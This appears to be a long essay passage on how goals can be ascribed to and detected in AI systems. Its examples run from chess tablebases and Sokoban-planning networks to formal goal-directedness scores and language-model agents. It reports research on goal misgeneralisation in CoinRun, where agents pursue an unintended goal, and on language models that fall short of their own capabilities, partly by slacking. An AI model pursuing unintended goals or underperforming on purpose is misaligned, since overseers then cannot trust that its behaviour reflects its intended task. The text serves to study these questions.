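The tablebase has explicit goals even though it is a lookup table. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Dennett's example of a pocket calculator to explain why. The calculator represents the rules of arithmetic tacitly, because its circuits conform to them without looking them up. If it looked up its answers in a table, the entries would be explicit representations, because the calculator would use them as representations. Similarly, each entry in the tablebase represents an outcome, and the program reads it to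 choose a move.

Another table could list only the best move for each position. The program would play the same chess, but the entries would be moves such as "rook to d7" and would not represent outcomes. If we wanted the program to lose, we could reverse the rule for choosing between entries in the first table, but we would have to compute a new table to replace the second. The second table resembles the rat that presses a lever out of habit, since both store what to do but not what it is for.

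*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, uses an imaginary lookup table to argue that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent. In Block's example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types out the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine could converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

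Block also gives a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's brilliant play therefore gives us no reason to think that he is brilliant. One objection to Block's argument is that the machine's table of conversations would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour would itself show its lack of intelligence.

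A tablebase is a real lookup table that performs perfectly, but it differs from Block's machine in that no person thought of most of its moves. They come from an earlier computation, so whatever intelligence they show belongs to that computation or its designers. Block's argument still seems to apply, because looking up a result takes no understanding of chess.

It doesn't follow that the tablebase has no desire to win. Block thought other arguments had already shown that behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants. For example, a person who wants an ice cream won't take one if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease. But an interpretivist can reply that the ascription works extremely well for the tablebase. If we assume that the program wants to win, we can predict that it will never throw away a won position, and we can often work out its next move without seeing the table. The pattern is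 also real by Dennett's definition, because a short program containing the rules of chess could regenerate every entry in the many terabytes of tables by working back from checkmate.

I find this reply convincing for won positions, where the program always forces the win, but not for drawn ones. A person who wants to win a drawn endgame sets traps and hopes for a mistake. The tablebase scores all moves that keep the draw as equal, so the program may play one that gives the opponent no chance to go wrong. Saying that the program "wants to win" therefore predicts an effort to set traps that it doesn't make.

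### Goals that nobody wrote in

The designers of a minimax program or tablebase decide what counts as winning and write it into the code. Designers have less control over a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses an agent's actions in a game, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The designers choose the reward, but they don't put a description of it into the network. Several goals could produce the behaviour that earned the reward, and training doesn't necessarily favour the one the designers intended.

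The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level often ran past it to the wall when the researchers moved it. The agents had kept their skill at getting through the obstacles but applied it to the wrong outcome, which the researchers called goal misgeneralisation. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents ran past it about a third as often.

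"It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the wall" predict the same behaviour on the training levels. Moving the coin shows that the second is the better description, but not whether the network represents the wall as a goal or has merely learned to keep moving right, like Alexander's robot carrying out its instructions. The network also estimates how much reward is still to come, and in one run that estimate rose far more as the agent approached the wall than when it approached the coin. This suggests that the network assigned value to the wall, but one run is weak evidence, and the rise in the estimate doesn't show what controlled the agent's movements.

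Researchers can look for a goal more directly by changing something inside the network. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues did this with a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels, or sets of internal values laid out like a map, that tracked where the cheese was. They could draw the mouse towards a place with no cheese by editing these values, although they could only partly control its path. The mouse also tended to head for the top right-hand corner, near where the cheese had been during training, so a single goal would not explain all its behaviour.

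Similar methods can show whether a network looks ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a strong move without searching through positions. In certain positions, altering the network's activity on the squares of its later moves had an unusually large effect on its first move. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the network's best move two turns ahead from its activity, with 92 per cent accuracy. They chose positions with a single best line of play, so these results don't show that the network looks ahead in every position.

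### Reading a network's plans

Networks trained to play Sokoban provide the most detailed evidence so far that a trained network forms plans. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. As in the Tower of Hanoi, players do better if they work out several steps before moving.

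Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this kind of network in 2019. The network in the 2025 study has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board, which carry over from one move to the next.

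The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so its designers gave it no separate model of the game for trying out moves. For the rat, "model-free" described choosing actions by their stored values, but here it describes only the training, so the trained network may still have learned to look ahead. Its behaviour suggests that it has. Networks of this kind solve 4.7 per cent more puzzles when they process the first position ten times before moving. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), they also walk in circles at the start of a level to gain time for more computation, a habit that the training encourages.

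But extra time could help a network that relies on complicated rules of thumb, so Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The network has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose actions influenced by those plans.

They tested for the first condition with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The predictions could be checked only after the game was over.

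Each probe took the 32 numbers for a single square as input and had five possible outputs, so it needed only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes were far more accurate than similar ones given the board itself. The researchers needed this comparison because a powerful enough probe could compute a solution from the board without using any information about the network's plans. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved the probes only a little, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

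The predictions, when drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network extended several at once. In one example, the arrows first followed an obvious route that would not work, then changed to a longer one that would. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They chose and interpreted the examples themselves, so this is weaker evidence than the probe scores.

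### Altering a network's plans

A probe can read information that a network never uses. Suppose two networks each store the direction of a target as a number, but only the first uses it to choose its move, while the second follows the wall. A probe would read the direction perfectly from both. Changing the number from "left" to "right" would make only the first network turn right. Altering an internal state therefore gives stronger evidence of an explicit goal than reading it does, because an explicit goal has to be a state that the system uses. The same applies to probes trained on language models.

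Bush and colleagues made this kind of change and report that they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans of their choosing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then studied a network of the same type without using probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels and labelled 59 "path channels". If a path channel for "right" is strongly active at a square, a box or the agent will later move right from that square. Another eight channels mainly mark where things are, especially the targets, and eight more pass on the next move. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

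To test these labels, the researchers erased the information the channels had stored from earlier moves but let the network recompute their values from the current board, which kept its activity close to normal. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them, which cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

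They also set channels to values that, according to the labels, should make the agent choose a different move. Over 10,000 moves, they recorded how often this worked:

| What they altered | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7 |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
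| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Activity read by a probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Activity read by a probe for agent movement | 20.7 |

The highest scores are the least informative about goals, because changing the last signal before the output will change a move whether or not the network has a plan. The box channels are more informative because they encode future pushes. The agent channels score lower partly because they affect the agent's moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included box-pushing moves in the scores.

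Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds its plans. Some weights start short paths next to boxes, targets and the agent. Others extend each path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. These tend to extend the path in a straight line, and turn it mainly when the way is blocked. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

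The researchers tested this explanation further on a larger level. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and longer paths tend to fade before they are complete. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. We would expect this sort of result if these weights build the plans, though one level doesn't show how well the method works in general. The researchers also found the same kind of weights in four other networks that they had trained separately.

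In Cummins's terms, the network represents its plan but carries out the rule for extending it without representing that rule. The planned pushes are explicit subgoals, because the network represents them before they happen and changing those representations changes what the agent does. It is less clear that getting every box onto a target is an explicit goal. The network marks the targets and starts paths from them, but the preference for getting boxes there may exist only in the weights, as the preference for early queen moves exists only in the scoring. One could test this by marking an empty square as a target inside the network while leaving the board unchanged. If the agent then pushed a box there, and found another route when a wall blocked the first, the target signal would be functioning as a goal.

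## A mouse looking for cheese in a grid: formal tests of goal-directedness

Researchers could test the Sokoban network's plans by altering them, but often we can observe only a system's behaviour. Several groups have tried to state exactly when behaviour justifies ascribing a goal. Their usual example is a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a grid. The grid is simple enough that we can calculate what the mouse would do if it wanted the cheese and compare this with what it does.

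### Guessing a goal from a path

People make this kind of comparison from infancy. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a film of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when the small circle repeated its jump than when it went straight to the large circle, although the straight path was new to them. Infants who had first watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way showed no such difference.

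Gergely and Csibra call this way of understanding actions the teleological stance. In their account, infants assume that an agent brings about an outcome in the most efficient way its surroundings allow. Unlike Dennett's intentional stance, this stance doesn't require them to ascribe beliefs or desires to the agent.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how adults guess a goal in 2009. People watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several marked places it was heading for. The model runs planning backwards. Planning starts from a goal and works out the moves, whereas the model starts from the moves and works out how likely they would be under each goal. It then applies Bayes' rule:

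P(goal | moves, maze) ∝ P(moves | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze).

Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with cheese at the left end and water at the right. It steps towards whatever it wants 80 per cent of the time, and at first we think it is equally likely to want the cheese or the water. It steps left, left and then right. These moves have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if it wants the cheese and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it wants the water, so the chance that it wants the cheese is now 80 per cent. If the third step had also been left, the chance would be 98 per cent.

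The maze matters because it determines which steps are efficient. If a wall forces the mouse to go right before it can turn back to the cheese, a step to the right is no evidence that it wants the water. The infants took the barrier into account in a similar way. The model's predictions were close to people's judgements, and closer when the model included the possibility that the figure changed its goal on the way. But the model assumes that the figure has a goal and only infers which one, so it would assign a goal to a rolling marble too.

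### An agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, added the possibility that the thing has no goal. They compare two ways to predict a sequence of moves. A "device" reacts to its immediate situation according to a fixed table, while an "agent" heads for a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If we consider both equally likely at first, then

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)).

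The test uses an object that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons and can be described as a device or an agent. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it. That makes 24 situations, and there are about 280 trillion ways to assign a move to each. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, so there are only four possible goals. Someone who treats the object as a device must learn from its path how it reacts in each situation, whereas a goal implies a whole route at once. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description gave to some of the paths, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

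| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of d between the columns means odds of eᵈ to 1. The odds are therefore about 940 to 1 that the object that goes straight to a balloon is an agent. The object that moves at random is probably a device, but the odds are only about 12 to 1 because neither description predicts its moves well.

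These verdicts depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. The object that changes balloons counts as an agent only because the observer allows for changes of goal. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, its number would be 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the object would count as a device. The four goals also leave out avoiding walls, which someone might ascribe to the object that turns at them. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their probabilities subjective.

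We also learn little about mechanism from the comparison. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing the network mechanically means listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The network would therefore count as an agent even if its goal were only tacit.

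They also consider a more general version in which devices include every possible computer program, with longer programs less likely. Some of these programs plan routes to goals, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a fixed amount added to the description to specify the planner. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest penalising devices for computing time. But if agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty for complicated goals. Whether a system counts as an agent or a device then depends partly on how we penalise planning.

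### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. The score is how much better we can predict a system by assuming it optimizes a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

In their simplest example, the mouse starts in the middle with cheese on its left or right, each equally likely. It can see the cheese and takes one step. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Supposing that the mouse wants the cheese doesn't tell us how good it is at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of competence. For each level, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it, in order to assume as little else as possible. At the junction this gives

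P(mouse turns to the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β is a number for the mouse's competence. A β of 0 predicts a coin flip, and a very large β predicts that the mouse almost always turns to the cheese.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best β gives to the mouse's choices, minus the same average for a coin flip. If the mouse turns to the cheese with probability p, the best β predicts exactly p. With logarithms to base 2, the score in bits is

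1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| How often it turns to the cheese | Best β | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | infinite | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Never | minus infinity | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 0.28 into 0.19 and 1 into 0.69.

The score in the last row follows from the definition, because a mouse that never gets the cheese is as predictable as one that always does, and its failures are as unlikely to be accidental as the other's successes. The researchers mention that one can give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse whose choices can't affect whether it gets the cheese scores 0. A mouse can score 10 bits across ten separate junctions like this one, so a higher score can mean more evidence of a goal rather than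 a stronger desire.

If we don't know what the mouse might want, we can try every utility function over certain outcomes and take the highest score. The outcomes must not include the mouse's own actions, or we could always find a utility function that fits perfectly, as we did for the controller. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model by the text it outputs would not be very informative for this reason.

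Even with suitable outcomes, the wrong goal can get the highest score. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid to a target area while avoiding a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four. The agent always behaved optimally for the real target, but its score for that goal fell as the target grew, because many other ways of behaving would also have succeeded. The agent kept going to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than its actual reward did.

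It is also hard to distinguish means from ends with this score. Suppose the mouse can get cheese only by stepping on a plate that releases it, and that its choices have no other connection with the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for stepping on the plate as for getting the cheese, even if the cheese is what it wants. Researchers could tell these two goals apart with a devaluation test, but the score covers behaviour only in the conditions they have chosen.

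### Beliefs to go with the goal

If the mouse at the junction couldn't see the cheese, we would also need to know where it thinks the cheese is. Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley argued in 2020 that physics gives us a reason to describe some systems by goals and beliefs together. We can legitimately predict an event by assuming a later one. If we assume that the mouse will soon have the cheese, and the cheese is on the left, we can infer that it will turn left now. But physical influences take time to travel, so if someone moves the cheese to the right, the mouse can't respond until some sight or smell of the change reaches it. To keep our predictions accurate, we have to include in our description something in the mouse that usually matches the cheese's position but can be wrong, which is roughly what a belief is.

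This explains why we should ascribe beliefs along with goals, but it doesn't determine which systems have either. We can also predict a falling stone's path partly from where it will land, and we gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to the stone.

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and McGregor proposed a stricter requirement in 2021. They interpret a system's internal states as beliefs only if those states change as Bayes' rule requires of the beliefs. For example, suppose the mouse sniffs for cheese and each sniff indicates the correct side 80 per cent of the time. A counter in its brain goes up by one after a sniff that indicates left and down by one after a sniff that indicates right. If the two sides were equally likely at first, a count of n means odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the cheese is on the left. We can interpret a count of 2 as 94 per cent confidence that the cheese is on the left, and each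 new sniff changes this confidence as Bayes' rule requires. The interpretation would fail if the counter could not go above 3, because another sniff that indicates left should make the mouse more confident.

We could also interpret the mouse as assuming that its sniffs are right 70 per cent of the time. A count of 2 would then mean 84 per cent confidence, and the counter would still follow Bayes' rule. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) write that the way a system changes constrains how we can interpret it. They also require the system to take the best action given its beliefs, so the mouse must turn left when the count is above zero.

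*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers only behaviour. It shows that any system without randomness acts in the uniquely best way for some combination of beliefs and goal. For example, we can always say the system believes that doing anything else would end its chances of success, much like Dennett's lectern. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

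McGregor and colleagues regard the result as a challenge for tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*, which are meant to recognise agents by their behaviour. The test can partly meet this challenge by penalising complicated goals. A goal that lists everything the system does is as long as the list, so it offers no advantage over a mechanical description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet use their own framework to judge which ascriptions are better.

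Their framework also shows how hard it can be to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a robot only needs to succeed once. Its first step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and taking it to room X. Otherwise, it fails and enters room Y. The robot can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in room X, and action B would bring a first success in room Y. The robot should choose B, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded. We can explain everything it does by saying that it believes it is in room Y, or equally well by saying that it thinks it is probably in room X but has no interest in a second success.

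### Rewards and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a system's reward from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, whatever the mouse does is as good as anything else it could do. Researchers therefore need some further reason to prefer one reward, as they do when they infer cost functions from people's reaching movements.

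Watching the mouse in other mazes can remove much of this ambiguity, provided that it always makes the best choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't help if the mouse may be irrational. They divide behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including any biases and mistakes. Several combinations fit a mouse that always takes the cheese:

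| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cheese is good | Chooses the best action |
| Cheese is bad | Chooses the worst action |
| Doing exactly what the mouse does is good | Chooses the action with the best immediate reward |
| Nothing matters | Does what the mouse does, whatever the reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a combination, isn't enough to identify the right one. Every combination that fits the behaviour can generate it, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few lines of code can turn the behaviour into either of the bottom two rows, so those rows are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly,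 which seems reasonable.

They also conjecture that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complicated than the trivial ones. They argue that a realistic planner would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for our mouse, since the shortest program for its behaviour may well be one that looks for cheese and works out how to reach it. The last row of the table would then contain the same program, labelled differently. We might find the right computation by choosing the simplest explanation and still not know which part of it to call the goal.

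Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The infants' expectation that agents act efficiently seems to be one such assumption, because it rules out the explanation that a mouse hates cheese and always makes the worst choice.

Even if we know a system's goal and that it chooses well, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows that the first succeeds in 60 per cent of ordinary patients and the second in 40 per cent. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that controls their blood pressure. The AI's model may predict that the first treatment will succeed in 80 per cent of these patients and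 the second in 20 per cent, or that the first will succeed in 40 per cent and the second in 80 per cent. Either model would fit all the earlier data, so the doctors can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when observers can rule out a decision. This is generally easier when the new condition was already common in the situations they observed. If most of the earlier patients had had the same blood pressure as the new ones, the models could not have differed as much. The results assume that the AI acts on some model of the world and that this model correctly predicted the effects of its decisions in the original setting, so the limits apply to an observer who already knows a good deal.

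### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, the grid contains no cheese. No path is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it may look the same as one wandering at random. They say this makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. In a footnote, they grant that the score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* would be 0, but object that 0 is also the highest score possible in this grid, so all behaviour would be equally directed at the cheese.

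The objection treats the score as a share of the maximum, whereas MacDermott and colleagues treat it as an amount of evidence. An experiment without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. The mouse may still want it, but we would have to put some in the grid to find out. The score is also 0 in another example, where the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, because every choice has the same utility.

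Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is stronger when they ask how finely we should describe the goal. A mouse that turns to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. It may want to eat now or to keep the cheese for later. At the junction, all these goals predict the same turn and get the same score. We could test whether colour matters by offering yellow wax, but we can always divide the remaining possibilities further. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure.

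In another example, two mice each decide where to go while watching what the other decides. A diagram of what influences what then contains a loop, which the method doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some cases like this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for studying agents that interact. It is less clearly an objection to objectivity, because we can remove the loop by dividing time into steps, so that each mouse responds to the other's previous move, and a quantity can be objective even if it is very hard to calculate.

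Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers will find goals by looking inside a system. They criticise *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which uses the internals of a system's policy to estimate whether the system has goals. They argue that two systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways, and that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. The thermostat's "too cold" state was a similar case.

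Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a neural network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. The networks sorted points into classes and had no environment in which to pursue goals. The classifiers read raw weights, which may be a poor place to look because different weights can compute the same function. Their failure doesn't refute the results from the Sokoban networks, which came from activity during play.

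Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that the measurements reveal only a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to describe it. The score is relative in this way, but it is still objective. Once we have fixed the outcomes, the utility function and the grid, everyone who scores a mouse that turns to the cheese 90 per cent of the time will get 0.53 bits. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it objectively. Dennett's real patterns are objective in much the same way. Because the score is relative, a system has no single amount of goal-directedness, and a score means little unless researchers state what it is relative to. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to saying this when they accept that such measures may be useful tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

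### What a capable agent must know

Everything so far suggests that we can infer rather little about an agent's internals from its behaviour. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals, each with several steps, must carry an accurate model of its surroundings.

They consider agents that receive a goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of steps, or a choice between two sequences, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to succeed at least a fraction 1 − δ as often as the best possible agent, on all goals of up to n steps. Someone who knows only what the agent would do can then work out the chance P that an action leads to a particular result, with an error of at most

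√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.05 if it is perfect at goals of 201 steps. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 101 steps. For rare events, the error can be large compared with their probability, so an agent may do well without knowing much about them.

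In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a lever sometimes opens a door. We tell the mouse to press it ten times and to bet correctly on how often the door will open. If the mouse always makes the better bet, and it chooses "more than six" over "six or fewer" but "seven or fewer" over "more than seven", then the chance of the door opening on each press must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. We can infer this range from the mouse's choices even if the mouse never represented the chance as a number.

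Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five possible actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover the environment with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not apply to agents that only need to get the next step right. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its behavior may reveal nothing about how likely its actions are to work. So a mouse can score a full bit at the junction without having a model of its environment.

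The theorem solves the third of three related problems. Planning finds the right behaviour from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from behaviour and a model, and Richens and colleagues find the model from behaviour and the goal. They distinguish their result from an older theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that certain controllers must not act at random, and a controller that always does the same thing would meet that condition.

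The new theorem assumes the agent can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result without that assumption. Both results use "world model" in a rather weak sense, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything, like the chess table that lists only moves.

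The theorem also can't show that an agent has a goal of its own, since it starts with agents that are given their goals. The blue-minimising robot seems to pursue a goal because a few simple reactions happen to suit its surroundings. The theorem does rule out that explanation for an agent that succeeds at many long and varied goals, because such an agent's computation has to contain detailed information about what its actions lead to.

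## Language-model agents

Like the agents in the theorem about world models, the AI agents that many people now use receive their goals as instructions. Someone types "book me the cheapest train to Leeds", and the agent looks up timetables, compares fares and buys a ticket. The agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Another program runs the model in a loop, carrying out each action the model writes and adding the result to the model's next input. Companies define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and use of tools.

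The goals of a language-model agent are harder to identify than those of the Sokoban network. Developers first train the model to predict text, but predicting what a murderer in a novel will do next doesn't require sharing the murderer's goals. They then train it by reward, which can produce goals that nobody intended, as it did in CoinRun. The model can also produce statements about its goals, but it learned from people's writing how they talk about theirs, so it might produce the same statements if it had none. And it can play a patient tutor in one conversation and a pirate in the next, so a goal may last only as long as the role.

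The instruction itself is the obvious candidate for an explicit goal. The model reads it before every step, and changing "Leeds" to "York" changes the ticket's destination, just as changing the destination in a route planner changes the route. We still need to find out what else steers the agent, and whether anything inside the network also represents the outcome.

### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, much the same task as the mouse in the grid. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol for each cell. It reasoned in writing and then chose to go up, down, left or right. The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. For each size and density of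 walls, the agent made ten attempts at each of ten grids. An attempt failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path.

The agent chose a best possible move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent in the largest. It always chose a best move on open floors, but did so only 67 per cent of the time in the mazes. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which is evidence that it wasn't relying on a simple trick such as always heading right.

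The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key, a difference that could be due to chance.

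If we assume this agent wants to reach the goal square, we can predict most of what it does, but not its interest in the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from text about games that keys lead to progress, and that the instruction doesn't fully suppress this association. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem relevant. In either case, the agent's behaviour depends on more than the outcome it was supposed to bring about.

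### Unable or unwilling

An agent that goes wrong in a large maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure competence separately. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is how well the model does on average, R₀ is how well it would do by acting at random, and R_c is how well it would do if it made full use of its capabilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best, and a strong one can score less by slacking.

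In one task, the model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm. To find R_c, the researchers use a separate task in which the model estimates the height of one block. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by someone who makes errors as large as the model's in that task and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

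Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The tallest two-block tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 15.3 cm. If the model could average 16.8 cm by using its own estimates, but its towers average 16.2 cm, it scores about 0.59.

Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models date from spring 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

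One could object that combining several skills is itself a skill, so a model might do badly on the larger job while trying as hard as it can. Everitt and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that the low scores differ from the general decline in performance as a text gets longer. They also found that a model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, as we would expect of a general tendency. But we can't tell from the score what the model was doing instead. A model that measures each block twice and starts building may be aiming only for a reasonably tall tower, or its training may have rewarded short answers.

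### A map in the network

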